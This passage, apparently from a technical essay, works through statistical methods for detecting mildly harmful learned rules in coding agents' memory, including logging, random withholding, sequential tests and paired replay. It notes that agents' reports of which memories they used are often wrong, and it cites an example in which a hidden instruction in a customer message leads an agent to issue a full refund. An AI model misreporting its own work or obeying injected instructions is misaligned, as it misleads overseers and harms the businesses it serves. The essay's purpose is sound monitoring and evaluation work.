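None of these studies measured how fast a mildly harmful rule spreads in ordinary use, so the growth rate here is invented, like the rest of the example. Suppose the agent handles 30,000 episodes a month, and the rule about failing tests at first applies to a single codebase and fires in 0.1% of episodes, about once a day. Rules derived from it then repeat the mistake in other codebases, with timeouts and with failures in unrelated modules, and the combined trigger rate doubles every month. The effect when a rule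 fires stays at 10 percentage points.

In the best case, the team that watches outcomes knows that the agent would succeed in exactly 80% of episodes without these rules. It also knows the pattern of growth, so it can give more weight to the later months, when the effect is larger.

The success rate in one month has a standard error of √(0.16 / 30,000), or 0.23 points. In the first month the rule lowers success by 0.01 points, which is 0.04 standard errors, and this doubles every month. With ideal weighting, the team combines the months by adding the squares and taking the square root:

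after six months: √(0.04² + 0.09² + 0.17² + 0.35² + 0.69² + 1.39²) ≈ 1.6

after seven months: √(1.6² + 2.77²) ≈ 3.2

The team needs 2.8 for the usual 80% power. The table gives the power of a single test run at the end of the month shown. Testing every month would require a stricter threshold to avoid extra false alarms.

| Month | Trigger rate | Extra failures that month | Extra failures so far | Power |
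|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3 | 3 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 6 | 9 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 12 | 21 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 24 | 45 | 7% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 48 | 93 | 13% |
| 6 | 3.2% | 96 | 189 | 36% |
| 7 | 6.4% | 192 | 381 | 89% |

For the first three months, the team is no more likely to raise an alarm than if the rule didn't exist. Outcome monitoring reaches 80% power only in month seven, when the rule fires in 6.4% of episodes and has caused up to about 380 extra failures.

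Growth does make detection possible. If the trigger rate had stayed at 0.1%, the same team would have needed about 350 years of traffic. Growth also helps a team that already suspects the mistake and can isolate the times the rule fires. That team needs 580 firings, which take 19 months at one a day but about four months and a week if the rate doubles every month.

Growth also makes the harm harder to measure. Few teams know the true success rate without the rule, so most compare the current month with earlier ones, which already contain some of the harm. In month seven the rules lower success by 0.64 points, but a comparison with month six shows a drop of only 0.32. A team making that comparison would detect the problem about one time in six, or 57% of the time if it used the average of all six earlier months instead.

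A randomised test can go wrong in the same way if both groups share a memory. Suppose the team hides the original rule from one group, but its descendants still lead the agent to the same mistake in half of the cases where the original would have fired. That group succeeds in 75% of those cases instead of 80%. The team needs about 1,250 such cases per group instead of 290, and even then the test will show only half the harm.

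By month seven, the original rule may cause few of the extra failures directly. If it still fires in 0.1% of episodes and its descendants cause the other extra failures, deleting it would prevent only 3 of that month's 192.

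## Getting more from ordinary logs

The invented team took seven months to notice the spreading rule because it watched only the overall success rate. It could have got more from the same episodes by logging which learned rules each episode involved, then comparing success rates with and without each rule.

### What to log

For one firing of the invented rule about failing tests, the log could contain:

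| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Memory version | Snapshot 412 | Shows which rules the agent had, and their wording at the time |
| Rules retrieved | Rule 37, full text | Separates episodes with the rule from episodes without it |
| Rules followed | Rule 37: reran the test, then merged | Helps reviewers choose episodes to read |
| Situation | Payments code, one network test failed | Allows comparisons between similar tasks |
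| Early outcome | Tests passed | Gives a first score |
| Later outcome | Fault returned on day 41 | Corrects the first score |

The situation field should contain only facts from before the agent read the rule. The rule changes whether the agent investigates the failing test, so if the team grouped episodes by that, the comparison would miss some of the harm.

Each rule needs a permanent identifier, and a rewritten rule needs a new one. Wang and colleagues record the identifiers of all the rules in the agent's context with each episode, and keep them there even if the agent later deletes the rules. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends tracking a memory's origin, revisions and later effects as well. Mistakes in this bookkeeping are easy to miss. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team that merges two logs and accidentally attaches strategy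 A's high score to strategy B. Overall accuracy could look normal even though the agent now makes different choices.

A team has to start recording early. Without this history, it can inspect what the memory contains now but can only guess which entry led to a past action, according to another survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026). For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents, and 11 rarely read their instruction files in full and couldn't confirm which rules the agent followed. Their tool asks the agent to report which memories it uses, but agents' reports of their own work are often wrong, so a separate check is safer.

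Xu, Li and Xu (2026) built such a check in *Delivered, Not Used*. Their software records the exact memory text in each request to the model, because long entries are sometimes cut short. A judge model compares this text with everything else the agent could see, then follows the agent's later actions. The comparison is needed because the agent may have planned to do what a rule advises before reading it.

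The check covered 8,000 coding episodes from three memory systems. Success rates were within 0.4 percentage points of an agent's with no memory. Most of the retrieved entries were irrelevant, and agents left 51% to 80% of the relevant ones unused. The judge found harmful use in 16 episodes, 5 of which still succeeded. The judge had the correct solution to each task, which a developer usually lacks in ordinary use, and it could still miss mild harm that looks like reasonable work.

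Comparing episodes where the agent followed a rule with those where it ignored the rule can be misleading. For example, the agent may ignore the rule about failing tests when a failure looks suspicious, so the two groups would contain different kinds of failures. Grouping episodes by whether the software retrieved the rule avoids this problem, but it dilutes the effect if the agent often ignores the rule.

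### Comparing similar episodes

With these records, the team can analyse each rule in five steps:

1. Find the episodes where the rule's situation arose, such as a test that failed once and then passed.
2. Split them by whether the software retrieved the rule.
3. Calculate the difference in success between the two groups separately for each type of task.
4. Average these differences, giving more weight to the types of task where the software retrieves the rule most.
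5. Compare the average difference with its standard error.

The main trap is that software retrieves rules for particular kinds of task. Suppose again that a quarter of the agent's tasks are hard. A harmless rule about database errors comes up mostly on those:

| Tasks | Successes with the rule | Successes without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45 of 90 (50%) | 125 of 250 (50%) |
| Easy | 9 of 10 (90%) | 675 of 750 (90%) |
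| All | 54 of 100 (54%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

The rule appears to lower success by 26 points, but the difference is zero within each type of task. Pooling different types of task can also hide real harm. If a rule came up only on easy tasks and lowered their success rate from 90% to 80%, it would look harmless if the agent's overall average were also 80%.

In *When to Forget*, Simsek (2026) measured this problem in simulations. The method counts how many successes and failures each memory was present for. After 10,000 episodes with memories retrieved at random, the resulting ranking of 100 memories had a correlation of 0.89 with their true usefulness. Simsek then made 30 very useful memories appear only on hard tasks, and the correlation fell to −0.33, meaning the ranking tended to place more useful memories below less useful ones. Counting only the hard tasks raised the correlation to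 0.14, but the ranking was still a poor guide to usefulness.

Adjusting for task type therefore helps only as much as the types capture what makes a task hard. Simsek suggests that developers could infer types from signals such as the agent's tool calls. Using tool calls for this adjustment is risky because the agent makes most of them after reading the rule, so the rule may have influenced them.

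Logs also can't be used to distinguish the effects of two rules that always appear together. In another of Simsek's simulations, a very useful memory and a nearly useless one got the same score when the software always retrieved them together. Their scores began to differ only when the useful one appeared alone in about 30% of episodes, though that figure depends on the simulation's settings. Large changes are easier to detect. In a test with real text, the success rate of an outdated fact about Czechoslovakia fell from about 97% to 17%.

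### Withholding a rule at random

Random withholding deals with both problems. When the software is about to retrieve a rule, it occasionally leaves the rule out at random and logs that it did so. Hard tasks then make up a similar share of the episodes where the rule was used and those where it was withheld, and rules that are usually retrieved together sometimes appear separately.

If the rule is useful, withholding it will cause some failures. The team can limit the damage by withholding rules only in low-risk episodes, such as those whose changes a person will review before release. The result then applies only to those episodes, because the rule could do more or less harm in others.

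The table shows how long the test takes for the invented rule, which would fire ten times a day if the software never withheld it. These times apply if all ten episodes are low-risk, and they double if only half are.

| Share withheld | Episodes needed | Days | Failures the rule causes meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 580 | 58 | 29 |
| 20% | 830 | 83 | 67 |
| 10% | 1,440 | 144 | 130 |
| 5% | 2,690 | 269 | 255 |

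If the rule is harmful, withholding it in only 5% of cases leads to almost nine times as many failures before the team finds out.

In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) tested a related method on questions about long conversations. The model could read six memories at a time. The software chose most of them in the usual way and drew the rest at random from a pool, making sure every memory in the pool appeared about equally often. Behnam and Wang estimated a memory's effect as the average score with it minus the average score without it.

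These estimates scored 0.66 at distinguishing the memories a question needed from the others, where 0.5 is guessing. Randomly removing memories from the store scored only 0.54. In 52% of cases, the removal didn't change what the model read, because the software wouldn't have retrieved those memories anyway. A team should therefore randomise what the agent reads and log whether the text changed.

The experiment looked for useful facts rather than mildly harmful rules, which take far more data to detect. In one of its designs, each memory appeared only five or six times. If the invented rule fired six times, the standard error would be about 19 points, nearly twice the size of the effect.

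### Why three retrievals are too few

To study how errors spread, Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if at least three test episodes retrieved it and their success rate was at least 5 percentage points below that of the other episodes. A rule can meet these criteria because the tasks in those episodes were hard. It can also meet them by chance, because three episodes provide very little evidence.

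Suppose an agent that succeeds 80% of the time retrieves a harmless rule in three episodes. If all three succeed, the rule isn't flagged. If even one fails, the success rate is at most 67%, which is 13 points below normal, and the rule is flagged. The chance of this is:

1 − 0.8³ = 1 − 0.512 ≈ 49%

The next table compares a harmless rule with the invented one, which lowers success to 70%. It assumes there are enough other episodes to give a success rate of almost exactly 80%.

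| Retrievals | Chance of flagging a harmless rule | Chance of flagging the invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 66% |
| 10 | 32% | 62% |
| 30 | 24% | 72% |
| 100 | 13% | 89% |
| 290 | 2% | 97% |

If one rule in ten were as harmful as the invented one, a rule flagged after three retrievals would have only a 13% chance of being harmful, up from 10% before the flag.

Wang and colleagues used these flags only for analysis, but they also tested an agent that deletes skills. This agent, their version of an earlier system called AutoRefine, regularly removes the lowest-scoring 20% of the skills it has used at least three times. The score is the success rate multiplied by log(1 + number of uses). A skill that succeeded in all three of its uses scores 1.4, while the invented rule would score 4.0 after 300 uses at 70% success, so AutoRefine would delete the skill with the perfect record first.

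### Testing hundreds of rules

Larger samples don't solve the problem of testing many rules at once. If a team tests 500 harmless rules with a 5% false alarm rate, it should expect about 25 false alarms. In about half of those, the rule will appear to help.

The strictest common remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each rule then has to meet a false alarm rate of 0.01%, so its effect must lie 3.89 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. With the usual 0.84 for 80% power, the sample grows by a factor of:

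(3.89 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 2.9

For the invented rule, the correction raises the sample needed from 290 firings per group to about 830, which takes 166 days instead of 58. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, found a similar tradeoff in tools that monitor machine-learning systems. The correction reduced false alarms, but the tools often missed more real changes. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, uses Holm's version of the correction, which relaxes the threshold slightly after each significant result, but with 500 rules this hardly reduces the sample needed.

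*False-discovery control* accepts some false alarms as long as they are a small share of all alarms. In the usual method, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, the team calculates a *p-value* for each rule, the chance of seeing at least as large a difference if the rule had no effect. The team ranks the rules from smallest p-value to largest and finds the last one whose p-value is no more than 5% × rank / 500. It flags that rule and every rule ranked before it.

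Suppose 20 of the 500 rules are as harmful as the invented one and the other 480 are harmless. The table shows what it takes to find 16 of the 20:

| Method | Firings per group | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 290 | 24 |
| False-discovery control at 5% | about 590 | about 1 |
| Bonferroni correction | 830 | 0.05 |

False-discovery control suits a team that will investigate each flagged rule before deleting it. It saves fewer episodes when there are fewer harmful rules, and almost none when there is only one.

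The team can also test fewer rules. If reviewers first read the rules and pick the 20 most doubtful, the test needs about 550 firings per group with the Bonferroni correction. The reviewers have to choose without looking at the outcomes used in the test.

### Checking results as they arrive

Most teams look at their results every day instead of waiting for a planned sample. With an ordinary significance test, each look adds another chance of a false alarm. Ten evenly spaced looks raise a 5% false alarm rate to about 19%, and a hundred raise it to about 37%.

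*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied a monitor that checks whether an AI judge has changed by repeatedly rescoring a fixed set of human-labelled answers. Repeating an ordinary test after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

*Cumulative sums* are a simple alternative. The monitor keeps a running total that rises with each failure and falls with each success, but never drops below zero. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) uses this method to watch groups of agents. For the invented rule, the total after each firing could be:

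new total = max(0, old total + x − 0.25)

Here x is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The 0.25 is halfway between the 20% failure rate without the rule and the 30% rate with it. A failure adds 0.75 and a success subtracts 0.25. After a success, two failures and another success, the total is 1.25. If the team raises an alarm when the total reaches 8, a harmless rule causes a false alarm about once a year on average. The invented rule sets off the alarm after about 130 firings, or 13 days.

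This speed depends on measuring the normal failure rate before the harm begins. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a cumulative-sum monitor that detected only 6 of 18 declining conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with another. The decline began with the first turn, so the monitor had no normal behavior to compare it with. The monitor's settings also came from a third model, which may have contributed to the poor results.

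The *sequential probability ratio test* can also clear a rule. After each firing, it updates a ratio of how well two explanations fit the results, one with a 70% success rate and the other with 80%. A failure multiplies the ratio by 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, and a success multiplies it by 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. With a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the team stops when:

ratio ≥ 0.80/0.05 = 16: treat the rule as harmful

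ratio ≤ 0.20/0.95 ≈ 0.21: treat the rule as harmless

On average, this takes about 70 firings if the rule is harmful and about 50 if it is harmless. A fixed-sample test needs 109, also assuming that the team knows the normal rate and looks only for harm.

*ConSol* (2025) applies this test to a language model's repeated attempts at a problem, and *AgentAssay* applies it to agents that may have got worse after an update. In *AgentAssay*'s example, the developer wants a 90% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80%. The paper reports an average of 34 trials if the agent has got worse, but its own formula gives about 54.

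Tests that remain *valid at any stopping time* let the team look whenever it likes and stop for any reason. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the rule is harmful. The gambler's money is multiplied by 1.5 after a failure and by 0.875 after a success. If the rule is harmless, the average multiplier is:

0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1

The gambler therefore expects to gain nothing. Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to 5%, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends it as a basis for continuous monitoring. If the rule is harmful, the gambler reaches $20 after about 110 firings on average. To watch 500 rules with the same overall false alarm rate, the team can raise the target to $10,000, which takes about 330 firings.

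*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) used this kind of betting to check whether a model's behavior had changed. In Li's tests, betting raised false alarms in 3% of runs and detected a subtle real change of judge in 97%. A carefully tuned cumulative-sum method raised false alarms in 8% of runs and detected the same change in 8%. On a second data set, the detection rates were 83% for betting and 40% for the cumulative-sum method.

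Sequential tests still require isolating firings. Li found that a monitor covering all requests never detected a mild decline in one type of request, while separate monitors for each type could detect it with the same number of expensive scores. For the invented rule, betting on all episodes takes an average of about 960,000 episodes, or more than two and a half years. Betting only on firings reduces the time to about 11 days.

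### What vaccine monitoring achieved

Vaccine researchers use sequential tests to find rare harms. In 2003, researchers working with the US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which draws on the records of several health organisations, replayed old data as if it were arriving weekly. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, they easily found the known link between a rotavirus vaccine and intussusception, a form of bowel obstruction. The Datalink formally adopted this kind of monitoring in 2005.

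The monitoring uses a version of the sequential probability ratio test that doesn't require researchers to guess the size of the harm in advance. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* explains that the researchers spread the total false-alarm risk they accept across their repeated looks at the data.

One signal concerned MMRV, a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. *Issues in pediatric vaccine-preventable diseases in low- to middle-income countries* reports 4.3 more fever-related convulsions per 10,000 doses (95% interval 2.6 to 5.6) among children seven to ten days after MMRV than after separate vaccines. *Combination Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Vaccine in Healthy Children* notes that clinical trials had shown no significant difference, partly because they were too small. Later observational studies found that MMRV roughly doubled the risk.

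That increase is 0.043 percentage points, less than half the invented rule's effect on the overall success rate. But it is much easier to detect because convulsions are rare in that short period. If the risk doubles from 4.3 to 8.6 per 10,000, the standard formula shows that detecting the increase takes about 55,000 doses per group, compared with 2.5 million episodes for the invented rule. Researchers also knew when each child was vaccinated and had chosen which harms to look for. An agent's developer could do the same by logging each time the rule fires and counting one specific failure, such as an intermittent fault in code that the agent has just changed.

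Early signals are weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because small samples limit how well researchers can adjust for differences between patients, so researchers follow them up with larger studies. A developer could likewise respond to an alarm about a rule by withholding that rule in randomly chosen episodes.

Researchers also check the method on drugs that shouldn't raise an alarm. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a test on the records of about eight million people. The method found the known harms of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for two drugs included as harmless controls. A developer could run the same check with a few rules that can't affect success, such as one about the spelling of comments. If those rules also raise alarms, the comparison is probably flawed.

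## Replaying the same situation with and without the rule

Comparisons from ordinary logs can't fully rule out that the tasks involving a rule were harder to begin with. *Paired replay* removes that doubt by running the agent twice from the same saved situation, once with the rule and once without it. Both runs start with the same code, request and failing test. Replay also gives results both with and without the rule each time it fires, while a live test gives only one of the two.

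### The procedure

For the invented rule about failing tests, the team could work like this:

1. Save the agent's state whenever the software is about to retrieve the rule. The state includes the code, files, databases, memory, conversation so far and the clock.
2. Choose a random sample of saved states, not just the ones that ended badly.
3. Restore each state twice and check that the copies match.
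4. Let one copy read the rule and withhold it from the other, leaving all other memories in place.
5. Give both copies the same tools and the same responses from outside, and stop them from changing real systems or the shared memory.
6. Run both copies to the end.
7. Remove the labels and any mention of the rule from the records, then score them in random order.

Hiding the labels keeps a scorer from favouring one version, but a scorer that trusts any passing test will still be misled. The team can avoid this by running the disputed test several hundred times on each copy's final code, which also means they don't have to wait 60 days for the fault to return.

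Both copies need a new run, even though the log already shows what happened with the rule, because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second try with nothing changed. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) accounts for this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. In 30 failed episodes, Zhang replaced one action with a promising alternative and also reran the original action. The alternative raised success by 8.5 percentage points over the reruns. A comparison with the recorded failures would also have credited the alternative with successes that came only from retrying.

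### Comparing identical versions first

Before testing the rule, the team should run the *same* version twice from each state and count how often the results differ. This measures how often results differ by chance alone.

Setting the model's randomness to zero doesn't remove this disagreement, as with Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agents. *MemCredit* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used that setting with a fixed random seed, and repeated runs of the same agent still disagreed on up to 6% of 134 ALFWorld tasks. The overall success rate varied by up to three points in either direction.

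Without this baseline, a replay study is hard to interpret. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) had an agent answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They deleted one document the agent had read, replayed the rest of the episode, and repeated this for 23,322 document readings. The median effect on the answer, the next search and the number of turns was zero. By a combined score, though, about 37% of the documents had helped the agent.

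Some of the deleted documents clearly could have affected the answer. In one case, a passage supplied the name of a governor, which the agent needed for its next search. But Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report no comparison of identical runs, so nobody can tell how many of the 37% reflect chance. Deleting a document changed answer quality by −0.02 on average in the direction that would show a benefit, with a standard deviation of 0.41. Gains and losses almost cancelled, as they would if many of them were random.

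A hundred identical pairs give a rough baseline. If 20 of them disagree, the 95% interval for the true disagreement rate is about 13% to 29%.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

When both copies succeed or both fail, the pair provides no evidence about which version is better. The evidence comes from *discordant pairs*, in which one copy succeeds and the other fails. *McNemar's test* uses only these. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the copy without the rule succeeds, and c the number in which only the copy with the rule succeeds. If the rule makes no difference, b and c should be about equal. The test reports an effect, with the usual 5% false alarm rate, when:

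(b − c)² / (b + c) > 3.84

Suppose the team replays 92 firings and finds ten pairs of the first kind and one of the second. The statistic is 9² / 11 ≈ 7.4, well over the limit. With so few discordant pairs, an exact calculation is safer. Eleven fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as ten to one 1.2% of the time, so the result is also significant by this test.

The number of pairs needed depends on the effect d and on the share of pairs that are discordant, s:

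pairs = [1.96 × √s + 0.84 × √(s − d²)]² / d²

For the invented rule, d is 0.10. If 12% of pairs are discordant:

[1.96 × 0.346 + 0.84 × 0.332]² / 0.01 ≈ 92 pairs

The table shows how this number grows as chance has more influence on the result.

| Disagreement between identical copies | Discordant pairs | Only the copy without the rule succeeds | Only the copy with the rule succeeds | Pairs needed | Runs |
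|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | 11% | 1% | 92 | 184 |
| 20% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 233 | 466 |
| 37% | 38% | 24% | 14% | 296 | 592 |

In the first two rows, the rule turns success into failure in a tenth of the situations, and the other discordant pairs arise by chance. In the last row, the agent succeeds 80% of the time without the rule and 70% with it, whatever the situation, so the two runs are effectively independent. Two identical copies of the agent then disagree in 32% of pairs if neither has the rule and 42% if both do, an average of 37%.

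The last row needs about as many runs as two separate groups of 290. Pairing therefore helps only as far as the shared situation determines the result. (The exact test is slightly weaker when discordant pairs are rare. With 92 pairs in the first row, its power is about 78% instead of 80%.)

Replay still saves calendar time in the worst case. The rule fires ten times a day, and each firing supplies both halves of a pair, so the team collects 296 situations in 30 days. A live test that splits the firings between two groups takes 58 days. If the team has been saving states, it can use last month's and finish in a day. Several firings in one codebase provide less evidence than the same number spread across many codebases.

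### When pairing saves little

Pairing works by cancelling whatever the two runs have in common. For n pairs, the variance of the average difference is:

[variance with the rule + variance without it − 2 × covariance] / n

The covariance measures how much the two results rise and fall together. If it is zero, pairing does not make the estimate less noisy, and if it is negative, pairing makes it noisier. The correlations between paired results in the three rows of the table above are 0.71, 0.22 and 0.

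Simulations can do very well by this measure because one random seed can fix every chance event. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared learned tax policies with and without a universal basic income in a simulated economy. Each of 22 seeds controlled the starting conditions, the economic shocks and the training of the policies. Results from the same seed had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99.

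Pairing the 44 runs gave an interval of −0.052 to −0.027 for the change in wealth inequality. Treating the same runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which doesn't show whether inequality rose or fell. Sharma's evidence comes from a single simulator, and the correlation was so high probably because each seed led both policies towards a similar tax system.

A team could try to replay a situation by giving two copies of the agent, one with the rule and one without, the same sampling seed. Statisticians call this method *common random numbers*. But a language model makes a random choice for every word. Once the two copies write different words, the next random number applies to a different decision in each, and the runs diverge.

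Sharing a seed can fail to cancel noise even with much simpler agents. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) compared two small neural networks, one with memory and one without, that searched for a ball on a grid. Both played the same maps with the same sampling seeds. The variance due to random action choices was 0.078 for one network and 0.131 for the other. For the difference between them, it was 0.211, about the sum of the two, so the shared seeds cancelled essentially none of this noise. Using the same maps did remove the variation due to map difficulty.

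In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) measured how much of the variation a shared environment can account for in agents built on language models. The agent handled orders and refunds in a simulated back office where tools failed at random. Sakib ran several attempts at the same task with the same schedule of faults, but let the model choose its words independently each time. To keep the faults aligned when the attempts diverged, the software tied each fault to the tool, the record and the number of times the agent had tried that combination, so the agent couldn't avoid an outage by rewording a request.

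Before training, the fault schedule explained 33% to 38% of the variation in results on a given task. The rest came from the model's own choices and how they interacted with the faults. Using the same schedule for both runs in a pair would therefore cut the number of pairs needed by only about a third, compared with replaying the task with new faults each time. Sakib had also set the fault rate high enough to matter, at 25% of tool calls, so sharing the schedule would probably help less in a more reliable environment.

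Sakib also found a case in which sharing luck made an estimate worse. The study was about training, where software compares several attempts at a task and adjusts the model towards the better ones. In a small worked example, sharing the grader's random errors made differences between scores 9% less variable but made the adjustments 2.2 times as variable. With the real agent, sharing made the main estimate of the adjustments less variable at all eight training checkpoints measured. Still, pairing doesn't necessarily help every quantity a team calculates from the runs. An average success rate also becomes less certain when many runs share a few fault schedules, because the runs cover fewer kinds of bad luck.

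### Running each situation more than once

If identical copies often get different results from the same saved state, the team can run each version several times from every state and compare the averages. This reduces random noise, but not how much the rule's effect varies between situations.

In the middle row of the earlier table, the variance of one pair's difference is 0.29. Chance contributes 0.20 of that, and the remaining 0.09 arises because the rule does harm in some situations and none in others. With k runs per version:

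situations needed ≈ 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.20/k) / 0.01

| Runs per version (k) | Situations needed | Days at ten firings a day | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 | 23 | 456 |
| 2 | 149 | 15 | 596 |
| 4 | 110 | 11 | 880 |
| 16 | 80 | 8 | 2,560 |

(This simpler formula gives 228 situations for single runs, slightly fewer than the 233 for McNemar's test.)

Replaying the same situation several times makes sense when the team has few saved situations and each run takes little computing time. If it has plenty, the same computing time is better used on situations it hasn't replayed yet.

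Reveron-Fonseca's experiment shows that the benefit of repeated testing depends on the source of the noise. To detect a 5-point gap in success, a researcher would have to train 43 pairs of networks if each network was tested once, or 36 pairs if each was tested three times. A yes-or-no verdict on whether a network had "acquired" the task was far noisier. Replaying the same saved networks with three new sampling seeds changed the verdict for 8 of 30. Testing each network three times instead of once reduced the number of pairs needed to detect a 10-point gap in these verdicts from 93 to 46.

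Repeating runs from the same situation is a poor way to learn which particular situations are harmful. Zhang took 172 moments from ALFWorld episodes and ran five possible actions from each, 16 times per action, then repeated this with new random seeds, for 27,520 runs in total. Estimates based on one run per action correlated at only 0.24 with the second set. With 16 runs per action, the correlation rose to 0.74, but the effect of the original action was distinguishable from zero in only 3 of the 172 moments.

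By the sample-size formula, detecting a fall in success rate from 80% to 70% in a single situation takes about 290 runs with the rule and 290 without it. So a team can learn from a few hundred replays that the rule does harm on average, but still not know which failures it caused.

### Checking the first action that changes

The comparison takes less compute if it stops as soon as the agent has made its next decision. For the maintenance agent, that means checking whether each copy merges the change or investigates the failing test.

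Comparing what the agent does with and without the rule shows whether the rule is firing at all. In the earlier example of an imperfect filter, the agent would have merged the change anyway in half of the logged episodes, so the copy with the rule would merge every time and the copy without it half the time. Twelve replays per version are enough to detect a difference that large about 80% of the time. The pair counts for McNemar's test assume that the rule fires in every replay, so the team can use this check to choose which situations to replay for that test.

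The team should then measure success in new runs of those situations. If it picks situations because the copies happened to behave differently in them, then measures success in the same runs, chance affects both the choice and the result. Zhang avoided this by choosing the alternative actions from one set of runs and measuring their success in the other.

Chance can change the next action too. Xu and colleagues correct for this in *ReplayLens* by calling each version twice and subtracting the disagreement within versions:

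excess disagreement = disagreement between versions − average disagreement within versions

If the copy with the rule always merges and the copy without it merges at random half the time, the two disagree in 50% of comparisons. Two runs with the rule never disagree and two runs without it disagree half the time, so disagreement within a version averages 25%, which leaves an excess of 25%. When there are only two possible actions, this excess equals the square of the difference in merge rates, here 0.5². Comparing the merge rates directly is clearer in that case, and subtracting the within-version disagreement is more useful when an agent has many possible actions.

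Sometimes the important decision comes later in the episode. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software for finding it. In the paper's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund only carries out the earlier decision.

The software keeps everything before a chosen step, has the same model redo that step, and lets the agent continue. It repeats this many times and compares how often the outcome is bad. But redoing an early step also redoes every later one, so a harmless early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redoing it still changes the outcome.

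Shah tested the method on artificial models with known causes. In one, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. Averaging each step's contribution over different combinations of steps assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those two steps and about zero to a third, irrelevant step. The total was 0.909, close to the true value of 0.91. The paper has no such test on real agent failures, and its demonstrations use mock tools.

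The same software can edit the agent's context instead of remaking a step, which is closer to what a team needs to test a learned rule. Shah's warning still applies, because the difference between two copies includes every choice the agent makes after reading the rule.

### Removing one memory at a time

MemCredit comes closest to paired replay of a single learned rule. Guo and colleagues restored an ALFWorld state, showed the agent its memories with and without one item, and compared its next step in the two cases. Most items recorded goals, observations and earlier failures, so they were narrower than general lessons. A step scored +1 if it completed the task, −1 if the action was invalid or repeated a known failure, and 0 otherwise.

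Of 1,041 comparisons from 45 tasks, 86.9% showed no difference in score. On average, a memory raised the score by 0.054. The gain was 0.176 just after a failure and 0.029 elsewhere. Guo and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.01) between a memory's similarity to the current situation and whether it helped.

Guo and colleagues trained a simple model on these estimates to choose which memories the agent should see. The agent then succeeded on 86.6% of 134 new tasks, compared with 65.7% when keyword matching chose the memories.

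The score would be too coarse for the invented rule, though. Merging a change and investigating a test are both valid actions, so both would score 0, and the harm would not appear until later. Each pair also ran only once, so chance may have produced some of the differences seen in 13.1% of comparisons. The 6% disagreement between identical runs can't simply be subtracted from that figure, because it is a rate for whole tasks, not single steps.

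### When a changed action does no harm

An agent can react to a memory without its results getting worse. In *ReplayLens*, Xu and colleagues changed the records of past actions and their scores, then looked at what the agent chose next. They swapped scores between actions, moved intact action-score pairs to new positions, renamed the actions everywhere, or moved the names while leaving the scores in place. Each change tests the agent's reliance on a different feature of the records.

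GPT-6 Astra's decisions depended on the scores. Swapping the scores changed about 81% of its decisions in a test with four possible actions, while moving intact pairs changed none.

Xu and colleagues measured changes in an agent's choices separately from their effect on success. In 24 debugging tasks, the agent saw four earlier attempts and chose from 12 possible patches. Swapping the scores changed its first choice in 60% of cases but its final choice in only 17%, because it could test patches and recover. Success on hidden tests fell from 100% to 87.5%, so counting every changed first choice as a failure would have overstated the harm almost fivefold.

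Comparing only first actions can also underestimate the damage. In another experiment, the agent designed a machine-learning system and could run three new trials before submitting it. Swapped scores changed its first trial in 71% of cases and its final submission in 88%, and the average result fell from 0.62 to 0.36. Both experiments gave the agent badly corrupted records and a fixed set of choices, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence of how much a mildly wrong rule would matter in open-ended work.

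Robots show the same gap between reacting to a memory and using it well. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) studied a robot that must return a block to the tray it came from. Both trays are empty when the robot chooses, so it must rely on memory to pick the right one. They gave the robot two different histories with the same current view and random seed, then scored each action against both histories.

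The action changed in all 64 pairs, but the robot chose the right tray only 73% of the time. It was right with both histories and all three random seeds in 20 pairs. In a second task, memory changed the movement in all 24 pairs but never changed which tray the robot moved towards. If any change in action had counted, memory would have seemed equally important in both tasks.

For a learned rule, the first action that differs between the two replays shows where to look, and the outcome shows whether the difference does harm. The invented agent, for example, merges far more changes because of its rule, but most of them are fine.

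### When the replay is not faithful

A paired result can be wrong even when the statistics are right, because the replay may differ from the original situation in a way that affects the outcome.

Recorded tool responses are the most common weak point. If the copy without the rule investigates the failing test, it may run a command that the original agent never ran, and the recording contains no response to it. Returning the closest recorded response gives the copy false information. Returning an error pushes the copy back towards what the original agent did, which makes the two versions look more alike than they are.

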